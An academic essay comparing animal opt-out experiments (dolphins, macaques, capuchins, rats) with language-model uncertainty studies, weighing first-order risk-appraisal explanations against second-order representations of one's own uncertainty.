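# First-order explanations of apparent metacognition in language models

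## Opt-out tasks and how they are given to animals and language models

Metacognition is the monitoring or controlling of one's own cognitive processes. For example, a student monitors her thinking when she doubts her answer to an exam question, and controls it when she skips the question and returns to it later. Psychologists have mostly studied metacognition in people, who can report how confident they are. Since the 1990s they have also looked for it in animals, and more recently researchers have looked for it in large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers often test animals and models with an opt-out task, in which the subject may decline a trial instead of answering it. Some monkeys, rats and language models decline more often on trials they would probably have got wrong.

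Declining a task can look like knowing what one does not know, but it may have a simpler explanation. A first-order explanation accounts for declining using only the subject's representations of the world, the task or the possible outcomes, not representations of its own mental states. The alternative is that the subject has a second-order representation, which is about another of its own states, such as how uncertain it is. The debate over these explanations developed around a small number of animal experiments, whose designs researchers have since adapted for language models.

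### The dolphin and the third paddle

J. David Smith and colleagues published the first of these experiments in 1995. On each trial, a bottlenosed dolphin named Natua heard one tone and had to classify it as high or low. Smith, Jackson and Church (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, recount that the tone was 2,100 Hz on half the trials, for which "high" was correct, and between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz on the rest, for which "low" was correct. The closer a low tone was to 2,100 Hz, the harder it was to classify, so 1,200 Hz was easy and 2,090 Hz was very hard. Once Natua had learned to answer with two paddles, the experimenters added a third, which earned no food but ended the trial and started another that they had chosen to be easy.

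Natua rarely touched the third paddle after low tones. His threshold, the pitch at which he could no longer tell high from low, was about 2,080 Hz, and he declined most often near 2,085 Hz. On hard trials he also swam slowly, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Observers who did not know which tone had sounded rated these behaviours. A general factor of hesitation, derived from their ratings, followed the same curve across pitch as his rate of declining.

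The natural reading is that Natua felt unsure and acted on the feeling. The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming reports in *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* (Scientific American) that Smith thought choosing the third response required recognising a lack of knowledge. Fleming thought the animal evidence as a whole was not enough to support such a strong conclusion.

Every hard trial had a tone just below 2,100 Hz, so Natua could identify the hard trials by pitch alone. In the 2009 review *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, the psychologist Robert Hampton points out that the dolphin could have learned that answering tones in that range rarely earned a reward, and touched the third paddle when it heard them. Hampton proposed testing this by moving the whole task to a new range, say 3,100 Hz against 2,200 to 3,099 Hz. An animal with a general ability to avoid difficult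 trials should immediately decline tones just under 3,100 Hz, while one that had learned about particular tones would have to start again by trial and error.

Smith and colleagues reply that 2,085 Hz is about a ninth of a semitone below 2,100 Hz. Trials came about a minute apart, with other sounds in between, and they doubt that any listener could remember so narrow a band as a class of tone with its own learned response. This is a good argument against a distinct "middle tone" that triggers declining, but a weaker one against the idea that near the threshold neither "high" nor "low" attracted Natua strongly, so he chose the third paddle by default.

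### Hampton's monkeys

Hampton had already tried to rule out several of these explanations in a memory experiment with rhesus monkeys, published in 2001. The design separates the decision to decline the test from the test itself, and much of the later argument depends on that separation.

A monkey first saw a clip-art picture on a touch screen, one of a set of four that changed daily. The picture then disappeared for a delay, which ranged from 12.5 to 200 seconds in the results that Crystal and Foote reproduce in *Metacognition in animals* (2009). On two thirds of trials, the monkey then chose whether to take or decline a memory test before the test appeared. In the test, it had to find the picture it had studied among distractors and touch it. A correct answer earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing. Declining always earned an ordinary primate pellet, which monkeys like less than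 peanuts. On the remaining third of trials, the screen offered only the test.

The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they had been made to take. Hampton then manipulated memory directly. On some trials he showed no picture at the start, so the monkeys had nothing to remember, and they declined the great majority of those tests. They also declined more often when he lengthened the delay. Smith and colleagues note that the monkeys declined far more often on trials without a picture than on ordinary trials with the same delay, which suggests they were not simply timing the wait and declining after long ones. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, cites several later experiments in which monkeys also declined more after long intervals or after seeing no sample.

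### What counts as passing

Hampton sets four conditions for any laboratory demonstration of metacognition in the broad, behavioural sense:

- There is a primary behaviour that an observer can score for accuracy or efficiency, such as picking the studied picture.
- Performance on it varies, since without errors there is nothing for good judgement to track.
- There is a secondary behaviour, also observable, from which the experimenter can infer monitoring or regulation of the first. Declining is the usual one.
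- The experimenter checks explicitly that the two go together, most convincingly by controlling what the subject knows, as Hampton did by withholding the picture.

Researchers usually judge opt-out experiments by a more specific, two-part standard, which Crystal and Foote trace to a 1999 article by Inman and Shettleworth on pigeons. The subject should decline more often as the task gets harder. It should also be more accurate on trials it chose to take than on trials it was made to take, and this difference, called the chosen-forced advantage, should grow with difficulty. Inman and Shettleworth also required the subject to choose before seeing the test.

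A hypothetical example shows why the advantage should grow with the delay. Suppose a test shows four pictures, and after a long delay a monkey remembers the right one on 60 trials in 100. It guesses on the other 40 and gets about 10 right, so its forced accuracy is 70 per cent. If it declines exactly the 40 trials on which it has forgotten, its accuracy on the rest is 100 per cent, an advantage of 30 points. After a short delay it might forget on only 4 trials in 100. Its forced accuracy is then 97 per cent, and declining exactly those 4 trials gains only 3 points. A monkey that declined 40 trials at random would gain nothing at either delay, because the remaining trials would contain the same mixture of remembering and guessing.

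Rats have also met this standard. In a 2007 experiment by Foote and Crystal, a rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short or long. It received six food pellets for a correct answer, none for a wrong one and three for declining. The rats declined most on the middling durations, and their accuracy there fell furthest when they could not decline. In *Metacognition in animals: how do we know that they know?* (2009), Jozefowiez and colleagues report that researchers have ascribed metacognition to rhesus monkeys, dolphins and rats on such criteria, and that pigeons apparently fail them, but question whether the criteria suffice.

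The doubt is justified, because more than one process can produce the pattern of behaviour that the standard describes. The standard requires only that something in the subject or its surroundings varies with the chance of being right, and that declining depends on it. This could be a tone, a delay, the animal's own fidgeting, a weak memory or a representation of the memory as weak. Crystal and Foote distinguish a primary representation, which a stimulus produces, from a secondary one, which operates on the primary. They argue that a method documents metacognition only if it ties the behaviour to the secondary representation. They concluded that the existing experiments, including their own on rats, had not done so, partly because a simple model with a constant tendency to decline can reproduce both parts of the standard. The philosopher Peter Carruthers had argued in 2008 that representations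 about the world could explain the animal results without representations about the self.

### Public and private mechanisms

Hampton sorts the possible explanations by the kind of information they involve, and illustrates the difference with two questions. In the first, a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. To answer, you search your memory for the title, which nobody else can do for you. In the second, a friend asks whether you could answer a question about psychology from his six-year-old. If you are a psychologist, you will confidently say yes, and probably be right. You base this on your training, your record with such questions and what you know about six-year-olds. You haven't searched for a particular memory, because you don't know what the question is. Your friend knows the same things about you and six-year-olds, and could predict your success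 about as well as you could.

Judging the child's question therefore needs only public cues, which are information about difficulty that an outside observer could use equally well. Judging whether you remember the Skinner title draws on privileged access, which means that a system can use information about its own states that an outside observer with the same inputs cannot. Researchers can measure this difference by comparing how well the subject and an observer predict the subject's success. The distinction between public cues and privileged access does not exactly match the distinction between first-order and second-order. No observer can see an animal's memory trace, yet the trace might directly cause the animal to decline, without the animal representing it as a memory or as weak.

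Hampton distinguishes four classes of mechanism. In environmental cue association, the subject learns to decline when it encounters an external feature associated with failure, such as a particular pitch or a long delay. In behavioural cue association, the cue is the subject's own behaviour, such as hesitating or looking back and forth between the options. In response competition, the subject declines because its tendency towards each answer is too weak to outcompete its tendency to decline, and it need not assess its confidence. In introspection, the subject responds to a private state, such as a feeling of uncertainty or the weakness of a memory.

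All four explanations could account for the dolphin's behaviour, but Hampton judged that fewer of them fit the 2001 monkeys. The monkeys' pattern of declining tests carried over to new pictures every day and to trials with no picture, so no learned feature of a picture can explain it. They chose before the test appeared, so they could not yet have hesitated over the options, and no test answer was available to compete with declining. Hampton also considers whether the monkeys could recognise from their posture or general arousal that they were in an attentive state, but this fits the trials with no picture only if seeing the picture triggers that state. Hampton concluded that introspection was the most likely explanation, but only tentatively, because the list of alternatives was probably incomplete. A decade later, Hampton (2019) was somewhat firmer, writing that some of the metacognition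 in monkeys appears to rest on introspection of private mental states. Crystal and Foote did not accept even the tentative conclusion, because they thought a fading memory trace could produce the same results without any representation of the trace.

### Giving the task to a language model

In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no agreed definition of metacognition. They report that many papers apply the term to any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output, and they find conflicting conclusions about whether models have metacognition. An advantage of the opt-out task is that its definition of success comes from outside the field.

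In the simplest form of the task, a model receives a factual question with four possible answers, A to D, and an option E for declining to answer.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a single letter. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit; the higher the logit, the more strongly the model favours that token as the next one. A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the probability of option i is

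p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(A)) + exp(z(B)) + exp(z(C)) + exp(z(D))]

where z(i) is the logit of the letter i and the researcher has restricted attention to the four answer letters. Logits of 4, 1, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.89, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02. Logits of 1.2, 1, 1 and 0.8 give 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. The model's top choice is A in both cases, but in the second it barely leads.

Entropy expresses this spread as one number. It is the sum, over the options, of −p(i) × log₂ p(i). For four options, it ranges from 0 bits, when one answer has all the probability, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. The two examples have entropies of about 0.64 and 1.99 bits. The entropy over answers and the probability of the top answer are both candidate confidence signals, meaning quantities that predict whether the system's answer is correct. The researcher calculates the entropy from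 the answer probabilities, and this calculation does not show whether anything in the model represents the entropy or uses it in deciding to decline.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment on this pattern and cites the animal studies as its inspiration. In the first phase, models answered four-option factual questions and could not decline. The researchers measured confidence in this phase so that the option to decline could not affect the measurements. They then used these measurements to predict which questions the models would decline in later phases, when declining was allowed. In the last phase, they told the models to abstain whenever confidence fell below a stated threshold, and varied the threshold.

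The first phase serves the same purpose as Hampton's forced trials and improves on them, because a model, unlike a monkey, can take the same trial twice as if for the first time. It starts each question afresh unless someone includes the earlier exchange in its input. The researcher can therefore see how a model answers the questions it later declines, and calculate the chosen-forced advantage question by question. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses a baseline test in the same way for its Delegate Game, in which a model may pass a question to a teammate.

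Other features of the animal task transfer less well to language models. Animals learn what the decline response is worth from food, over many trials, whereas a model can read the rules in its instructions. Reward during the test therefore cannot explain the model's choices, but what it learned in training about which questions to decline still could. The simple five-option form also lacks Hampton's separation between choosing whether to take the test and taking it. Option E appears alongside A to D, and the same softmax distributes probability among all five. This is much closer to the dolphin's third paddle, and response competition remains a possible explanation.

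A confidence signal is well calibrated when its values match the frequency of correct answers, so that 75 per cent of the answers given with 75 per cent confidence are right. Its sensitivity is the degree to which it separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) describe a multiple-choice task on which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, was poorly calibrated because it was overconfident, but moderately sensitive. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 77.8 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50 per cent. An opt-out task depends chiefly on sensitivity, because a subject that is overconfident by a constant amount can still decline the right questions if it sets a higher confidence threshold for answering.

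Researchers can also look for confidence signals earlier in the computation. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Researchers fit the weights on examples with known outcomes, such as questions the model answered correctly or incorrectly, and then test the probe on new examples. If the probe predicts success on these, the activations contain information about whether the answer will be correct. This alone does not establish that the model uses that information. The probe may also have picked up something an outside observer could see, such as the topic of the question.

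### Why the model's own account does not settle it

Hampton observes that verbal reports are part of the evidence for private introspection in people, but that in animals, which cannot talk, researchers can only argue for it by excluding other explanations. A language model readily produces statements about its own uncertainty, but these may not be enough to show introspection.

A language model's statements of uncertainty are hard to interpret because models learn to predict text that people wrote, and people often write about being sure, half-remembering or having no idea. They do so in recognisable circumstances, such as when a question is obscure or asks for an exact date. A model that has learned these patterns can write "I'm not certain about this" in the right places for the same reason that it can write a plausible description of toothache. The sentence may be accurate, and it may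 even draw on a state of the model that tracks error, but its fluency isn't evidence of that, because training would produce fluent sentences either way.

Later training also changes how models express confidence. Steyvers and Peters report that models seem reluctant to express uncertainty, and suggest that one reason is that developers adjust them to suit people, who prefer answers without hedging. But training has also made models' statements of confidence more informative. In the studies they review, confidence measures taken from token probabilities tend to separate right from wrong answers better than the confidence models state in words, so a model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to the information in its output probabilities.

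For this reason, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* treats models' statements as indirect evidence rather than taking them literally, and scores the choices models make in its games. Researchers then have roughly the same kind of evidence about a language model as they had about the dolphin. They know which trials it declined and how well it does when it has to answer, and must work out from these what led it to decline.

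## Being uncertain and representing one's uncertainty

Hampton tentatively concluded that his monkeys were responding to a private state, such as a weak memory, when they declined tests. Carruthers can accept this, but denies that the monkeys had to represent that state. On his account, an animal facing a hard trial foresees a poor outcome from any answer it could give, appraises declining as less risky, and declines. It declines because it is uncertain, but it need not represent its own uncertainty.

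### Declining as an appraisal of risk

Many first-order explanations of declining are associative, attributing it to past rewards that strengthened or weakened the animal's tendency to respond in a particular way to a particular stimulus. Carruthers thinks these explanations underestimate monkeys. In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) accept that monkeys make flexible, controlled decisions, and base their account on research into how people decide without reasoning in words. People deciding this way imagine the actions open to them, anticipate the likely results, and find each action attractive or unattractive.

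Researchers often give macaques a task in which they classify a patch of dots as sparse or dense. A right answer earns food, a wrong one brings a dull wait, and declining to answer starts the next trial immediately. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers describes how a monkey could solve this task. On this account, the monkey mentally rehearses pressing the "dense" key. It knows how the task works, so when the dots are hard to judge, it appraises this action as unlikely to succeed. This appraisal produces a bad feeling directed at the action. The same happens when it rehearses pressing "sparse", but not when it considers declining, so declining seems best.

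For example, suppose the food is worth 1, the wait −2 and declining 0. If the dots look 90 per cent likely to be dense, pressing "dense" is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so the monkey should answer. If they look only 55 per cent likely, pressing "dense" is worth 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 2 = −0.35, so it should decline. With these values, the monkey should answer only when one answer is more than two-thirds likely to be right. The calculation uses facts about the dots, the food and the wait, but none about the monkey's state of mind.

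Carruthers and Williams explain Hampton's memory experiment in the same way. A monkey that still has an image of the studied picture in working memory, the short-term store for information in current use, expects to find the match and takes the test. If it has lost the image, or never saw a picture, the test looks less promising than the ordinary pellet. The monkey's choice depends on whether it remembers the picture, but it does not have to monitor whether it does. They add that part of having a memory is acting differently than one would without it.

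Carruthers and Williams extend the account to animals that look for information. Macaques that have not seen which of two places contains food will look before they choose, as if they knew they did not know. Carruthers and Williams attribute this to a state resembling curiosity, whose content is a question about the world ("where is the food?") rather than a wish to gain knowledge. Failing to find the answer in memory triggers the state, but the state is not about that failure. Pigeons, which apparently fail the usual opt-out standard, will accept a smaller reward to learn sooner whether a reward is coming.

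People who take the same opt-out tests as monkeys decline similar trials, and say they did so because they were aware of being uncertain. Carruthers and Williams consider these reports weak evidence of why they declined. People constantly explain behaviour by mental states, so they can work out afterwards that they declined because they were uncertain. They may not have been aware of their uncertainty at the time, and even if they were, the awareness may have made no difference.

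### Control without representation

Psychologists sometimes call a process metacognitive because it stands above others and controls them. Carruthers and Williams object that a process can stand above another without being about it. The thought "the left-hand line is longer" is about a line. The thought "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is about the thinker, and only this one is second-order. Their argument has five steps:

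1. One cognitive process can control another, or monitor its output, without representing it.
2. A subject's uncertainty can therefore affect whether it declines even if nothing in the subject represents that uncertainty.
3. Appraising the likely outcomes of the available actions would lead a subject to decline on hard trials, and requires only representations of the task, the actions and their outcomes.
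4. People decide under risk by making such appraisals, and monkeys have the capacities that this requires.
5. Declining on hard trials therefore does not show that a subject has a second-order representation.

Attention is their main example for the first step. It changes what a person perceives, for example by making one voice stand out in a crowded room, but nobody thinks that attention represents perception. Monitoring can work the same way. Part of the attentional system checks sights, sounds and memories that a person is not attending to, and draws attention to any that matter. It responds to what they are about, such as a nearby snake, and not to the fact that they are perceptions or memories.

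Carruthers and Williams can still accept that a creature could represent uncertainty without having a concept of it. Someone who sees a bear as a dark shape in a forest and thinks "that might be dangerous" is thinking about the bear, even if she does not recognise it as one. An animal might represent its own uncertainty in a similarly crude way, and they would count this as second-order. They deny only that declining is evidence of such a representation.

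The third step is the most open to challenge. The appraisal is useful only if it predicts failure on the trials where the monkey is likely to fail, so it must depend on how well the monkey has seen the dots or remembered the picture. Carruthers could reply that fog makes driving look dangerous to a driver who is thinking about the road and not about her eyesight. Similarly, an ambiguous view of the dots could make both answers look unpromising. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether some intermediate state in the monkey registers the ambiguity and informs the appraisal.

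Carruthers and Williams also argue from evolution that if monkeys could already represent their own uncertainty, natural selection should have made people much better at it, because human life depends so heavily on learning. Yet people judge their own knowledge rather poorly, learn to do so late in childhood and vary across cultures in how they do it. They offer this argument only as an initial consideration, and it is not a strong one. A crude signal of uncertainty might have been good enough for most purposes, and the explicit judgements that people make poorly may draw on much more than that signal.

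### The gatekeeper and the capuchins

Smith and his collaborators replied in *Metacognition is prior* (Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2009) that Carruthers had reintroduced metacognition under another name. Carruthers had proposed in 2008 that when two plans are nearly equal in strength, a gatekeeping mechanism stops the animal from acting on whichever is momentarily stronger and starts a search for more information. Couchman and colleagues argue that such a mechanism assesses whether the animal's first-order processes can produce a correct response, and so meets the definition of a second-order process.

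Carruthers can answer by distinguishing between controlling a process and representing it. The gatekeeper might be sensitive to the closeness of two plans without representing that closeness. In a tug-of-war between evenly matched teams, the rope stays where it is because the teams are equally strong, although nothing measures their strength. A referee who noticed that the rope was not moving and stopped the match would be responding to the even balance as such. The gatekeeper lies somewhere between the rope and the referee, and its description does not settle which it resembles more. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, rejects identifying metacognition with the gatekeeping mechanism.

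Couchman and colleagues also argued from the behaviour of capuchin monkeys. In one version of the dots task, capuchins could classify a patch as sparse, middling or dense, and they readily learned to use the middle response. In a matched version, the third response was to decline, and they almost never used it. Couchman and colleagues reasoned that capuchins are good at first-order tasks, so they should have learned to decline too if declining were a first-order response.

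Carruthers and Ritchie suggested in 2012 that capuchins might simply be less sensitive to risk. With two answers to choose from, an animal that guesses still wins half the time. Carruthers and Williams report that Beran and colleagues later made guessing riskier by having capuchins choose among six items, so a guess would succeed less than 20 per cent of the time. The capuchins then began to decline adaptively.

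The earlier calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a capuchin minds the wait much less than a macaque does, so the wait is worth only −0.5 to it. It should answer whenever its best option is more than one-third likely to be right. With two options, the better one is always at least one-half likely to be right, so the capuchin should never decline. With six, the best option can be as little as one-sixth likely to be right, so declining is sometimes worthwhile.

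This result removes the objection based on capuchins, because it shows that they can decline adaptively when they have enough reason to. It supports the risk account itself less strongly. The experiment changed the capuchins' incentive to decline, and an animal that represented its own uncertainty would also have more reason to decline when guessing was riskier.

### Confidence judgements and declining in autistic adults

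A more direct test is whether people decline hard trials using the same abilities they use to judge their own confidence. Carruthers believes that people judge their own minds with the ability they use to work out what others think, which psychologists call mindreading. Autistic people often have difficulty with mindreading, so Carruthers predicted in *Two Concepts of Metacognition* that they would be less accurate in judging their own uncertainty but would decline hard trials as well as anyone else.

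Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, including Carruthers, tested the prediction in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (2019) with 21 autistic adults and 22 neurotypical adults of similar age and IQ. In the implicit task, modelled on the animal experiments, participants saw two lines or two patches of dots and had three seconds to click on the longer line or the patch with more dots. A right answer won 10p and a wrong one lost 10p. Participants could also click on a red arrow to skip the trial at no cost. The researchers scored each person by how much harder the skipped trials were than the ones they took.

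In the explicit task, participants had to choose a line or patch on every trial and then answer yes or no to the question "Are you confident?". The researchers scored these judgements with a statistic called gamma:

G = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Here a and b are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the person was confident about, and c and d are the numbers of right and wrong answers that they were not confident about. A person with a = 35, b = 8, c = 7 and d = 10 would score (350 − 56) / (350 + 56), or about 0.72. A score of 0 means that confidence was unrelated to accuracy, and the maximum score is 1.

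Both groups skipped trials that were harder than the ones they took, and the researchers found no significant difference in how well they did so. On the explicit task, the autistic group had significantly lower gamma scores, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, although it judged the lines and dots about as well as the other group. Across all participants, scores on the two tasks were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.12). Scores on separate mindreading tests explained 14 per cent of the variation in gamma and less than 1 per cent of the variation in adaptive skipping.

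The correlation is less informative than it looks, because participants rarely skipped. The autistic group skipped about 6 per cent of the 60 trials (roughly four each) and the neurotypical group about 13 per cent (roughly eight each). A score based on so few skips is noisy, and noise would hide a real relationship with gamma. With 43 participants, a measured correlation of 0.12 is also compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4.

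In the explicit task, answering "no" to the confidence question neither won nor lost money, just like clicking on the arrow in the implicit task, and answering "yes" carried the same stakes as answering in the implicit task. Participants could therefore have used an appraisal of risk in the explicit task too. The difference between the groups suggests that asking people about their confidence led them to do something else, but the design does not show what they did.

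Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, reduced the problem of rare skipping by having participants place a high or low bet on each answer. Autistic children and adolescents again did worse than neurotypical ones on explicit confidence judgements but not significantly worse on the bets. In a second experiment, neurotypical adults did the tasks while doing another that required mindreading. This made their confidence judgements less accurate but did not significantly affect their betting. A third experiment added other distracting tasks to check whether distraction in general caused the effect.

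Together these experiments are good evidence that people can decline or bet sensibly without the abilities they use for explicit judgements of confidence. They do not rule out that declining involves some second-order representation. Nicholson and colleagues do not claim that macaques are incapable of metacognition, or even that macaques do not use it in these tasks, only that the tasks do not necessarily test for it. Carruthers and Williams concede that implicit and explicit metacognition could be two separate capacities, though they see little reason to think so. They point out that anyone who separates the two must give up the idea that what monkeys do is a first step towards human self-awareness.

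### Proust on feelings that evaluate

The philosopher Joëlle Proust believes there are two capacities, which she calls conceptual and procedural metacognition in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019). Conceptual metacognition consists of judgements that draw on beliefs about oneself and the task, such as "I am bad at remembering names". Procedural metacognition is monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive activity through feelings, without representing mental states as mental states.

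On Proust's account, the brain picks up cues from its own processing, such as how soon an answer begins to form, how long it takes and how many alternatives come to mind. It has learned which cues precede success. When the cues are worse than expected, the animal has a feeling of difficulty or doubt, which it can use to decide whether to go on. The feeling evaluates the task, as in "this is difficult", and does not describe the animal as uncertain.

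Proust supports this with an experiment by Goupil and Kouider on infants aged 12 and 18 months. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes, and after a delay the infant pointed to a box and searched in it. The toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so the researchers could measure how long the infant kept looking. Proust argues that if memory strength directly controlled the search, how long infants searched should have depended only on the delay, but it also depended on whether they had pointed correctly. However, memories can differ in strength even after the same delay. A stronger memory could make an infant more likely to point to the right box and more willing to keep searching there, which is a first-order explanation.

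Carruthers objects that if monitoring without representation counts as metacognition, then much of what the brain does, including controlling movement, also counts, and the term becomes trivial. Proust replies that procedural metacognition covers only activities that aim at information, such as remembering or identifying something, and only where a conscious feeling informs the decision without dictating it. An animal about to leap across a gap is usually assessing its ability to make the jump rather than whether it knows enough to make it, so on Proust's account this assessment usually isn't metacognition.

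This reply gives the term a reasonable boundary, but much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "metacognition". Proust agrees with Carruthers that feelings do not represent mental states as such. Yet a feeling of doubt, as she describes it, varies with how well the animal's processing is going, guides its decisions and can mislead it. By Carruthers and Williams's standard, under which one can think about a bear without recognising it, such a feeling might be a crude representation of the animal's own state. That would require the feeling to be about the processing rather than the task, and neither the behaviour nor the feeling makes it obvious which it is about.

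### Morgan's canon and the burden of proof

Comparative psychologists have traditionally placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the more sophisticated explanation. They follow Morgan's canon, C. Lloyd Morgan's nineteenth-century rule that researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological process if they can fairly explain it by one lower on the scale of psychological evolution and development. Anyone who claims that a monkey represents its own uncertainty would therefore have to rule out the first-order explanations.

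Morgan's canon sensibly guards against taking behaviour at face value, but it is hard to apply here because it is unclear which process is higher. In Carruthers's account, the monkey imagines several actions, forecasts their results and compares how it feels about them. A monkey that has a simple internal signal of uncertainty, and has learned to decline when the signal is strong, might need less complex processing, even though its signal would be second-order.

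Appeals to simplicity can also support either a metacognitive or a first-order explanation. If people and macaques behave alike on the same task, the simplest assumption is that they do so for the same reason, since the species are related. Proust uses this argument to attribute conscious feelings of uncertainty to animals. Carruthers and Williams accept that people and monkeys solve the tasks in the same way, but argue that both use first-order means.

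The canon gives even less guidance for language models, which have no place on a scale of psychological evolution. Models learn from human writing, so a process that looks advanced in an animal might come easily to them. A more modest rule, which needs no such scale, is that a result favours neither a first-order nor a second-order explanation if both predict it. Someone who argues for a second-order representation therefore needs a result that first-order explanations do not predict. Under this rule, unlike the canon, inconclusive evidence does not establish the first-order explanation.

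### Three requirements for a second-order representation

When a language model gives four possible answers nearly equal probabilities, this flat distribution is a way of being uncertain about the question. It does not represent that uncertainty, just as a monkey's weak memory does not represent its own weakness. To represent its uncertainty, the model would need another state about the flatness of the distribution.

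Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for deciding when part of a language model represents something: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Harding draws them from widely held views in the philosophy of cognitive science, and treats them as building blocks for a theory and not as a strict definition. Harding's examples concern properties of the model's input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. For a model's own uncertainty, the criteria become three requirements:

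- The state carries information about how flat the distribution over answers is.
- The model uses the state as information about that flatness.
- The state can be wrong about the flatness, for example by indicating a flat distribution when the model strongly favours one answer.

The requirement of information is the easiest to meet. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures information by how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If U is whether the distribution is flat or peaked, and R is the candidate state, the information that R carries about U is

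I(R, U) = H(U) − H(U|R)

where H(U) is the entropy of U and H(U|R) is the entropy that remains once R is known. Suppose that half of a model's distributions are flat, so that H(U) is 1 bit. If R correctly indicates flat or peaked 90 per cent of the time in both cases, H(U|R) is about 0.47 bits and R carries about 0.53 bits of information. If R is right only half the time, it carries none.

A successful linear probe shows that a model's activations meet this requirement, but a state that tracked only the topic of the question could meet it too. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues more generally that a system's state can have high mutual information with something without representing it.

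Use is a stronger requirement. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several disciplines, suggests that information in one part of a system may not count as a representation if no other part can draw on it. The system must also use the information for what it indicates. In Yetman's example, someone who uses a map of Toronto to mop up spilled milk, rather than to find her way, is not using its information about the streets.

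Researchers can test whether a model uses a state that may represent its uncertainty by changing that state while holding the probabilities of the answers fixed. If the model then declines to answer more or less often, the state affects declining. This doesn't show that the state represents uncertainty, because it might only be a tendency to decline. Such a tendency would normally be stronger when the distribution over answers was flat, and strengthening it would make the model decline more, but it would not represent the distribution.

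Varying the stakes helps to distinguish a representation of uncertainty from a tendency to decline or an appraisal of the risk of answering. If a researcher raises the penalty for wrong answers and keeps the question the same, the tendency to decline and the appraised risk should both rise. A representation of uncertainty should stay the same, because the model is as sure of the answer as before. It should also affect other behaviour that depends on being sure, such as how much the model bets or whether it looks something up. Proust cites similar evidence from rats, in which the activity of some neurons tracked whether the rat had chosen correctly and not how much reward it could expect. But this kind of evidence cannot exclude a first-order estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, which would also stay the same when the stakes changed.

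The requirement that the state can be wrong helps with this remaining case only if we specify what the state would be wrong about. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to Sydney as the capital of Australia. The model is wrong about Australia, but a second-order state that indicated a peaked distribution would be right, because the model does strongly favour one answer. A state that indicated a flat distribution would be wrong about the model, even if it led the model to decline to answer and so avoid a mistake. A model can therefore be poorly calibrated without misrepresenting its own uncertainty.

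The most informative trials are those on which the candidate state and the distribution indicate different levels of uncertainty, either naturally or because a researcher has altered one of them. If declining follows the distribution on these trials, the candidate state is not guiding it. If declining follows the state, the state influences it independently of the distribution. If a researcher artificially flattens the distribution without changing the question, a state that represents the model's uncertainty should normally change too, while one that represents the question's difficulty should not.

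Not every philosopher makes the possibility of error a separate condition for representation. Yetman gives jointly sufficient conditions that don't mention error, and argues against tying representation to successful behaviour, since a person who consistently misreads a map still has a map. But the requirement is important here because it distinguishes being uncertain from representing one's uncertainty, since a flat distribution can be inaccurate about the world but not about its own flatness.

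### Predicting what a speaker like oneself would know

Carruthers's theory of how people judge their own minds suggests another way a model might estimate its confidence. On his view, which Nicholson and colleagues call the one-system theory, people interpret themselves with the same mindreading ability they apply to others, not with a special faculty for looking inward. They do have some extra evidence in their own case, such as inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings.

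A language model has learned to predict what many kinds of speaker would write, which involves predicting what they would know. A pharmacist in a story will probably know the usual dose of a common drug, while a child will not. When a user asks a model how sure it is of an answer, the model might predict what an AI assistant would know, just as it would for any other speaker. It would then express high confidence about the capital of France and low confidence about the name of a village's mayor in 1931. These estimates would often be right, and the model could produce them without using its distribution over answers.

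The model might also use its own behaviour as evidence that it is uncertain. *Submetacognition* (2026), a conference abstract about people and animals, proposes that agents infer their mental states from their own behaviour, and rarely or never need to represent those states to act flexibly. A model that has written several hesitant sentences has them in its input, and could conclude from them that it is unsure, much as a reader would.

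An estimate of this kind complicates the distinction between first-order and second-order explanations. If the model represents what it knows, and not just how hard the question is, the estimate has second-order content and can be wrong. But it may rest entirely on public cues and give the model no privileged access to its own state. It would also fail the three requirements as applied to the flatness of the distribution, because it would concern what the model generally knows, not how strongly the model favours an answer on this occasion.

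The two ways of estimating confidence should give different results when a model knows unusual things. Suppose researchers train a model on the names of several hundred village mayors without telling it about the training. A model that judges its confidence by predicting what an AI assistant would know should still express doubt about these names, even when it gives them correctly and with high probability. A model that draws on its own distribution over answers should become more confident about the names it has learned and stay doubtful about others.

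## Difficulty cues in the question

A language model might doubt that it can name a village's mayor in 1931 simply because hardly anyone could. It would then be responding to the question rather than to its own state. The equivalent explanation for animals is Hampton's environmental cue association, in which an animal learns to decline a test when it encounters a cue associated with failure.

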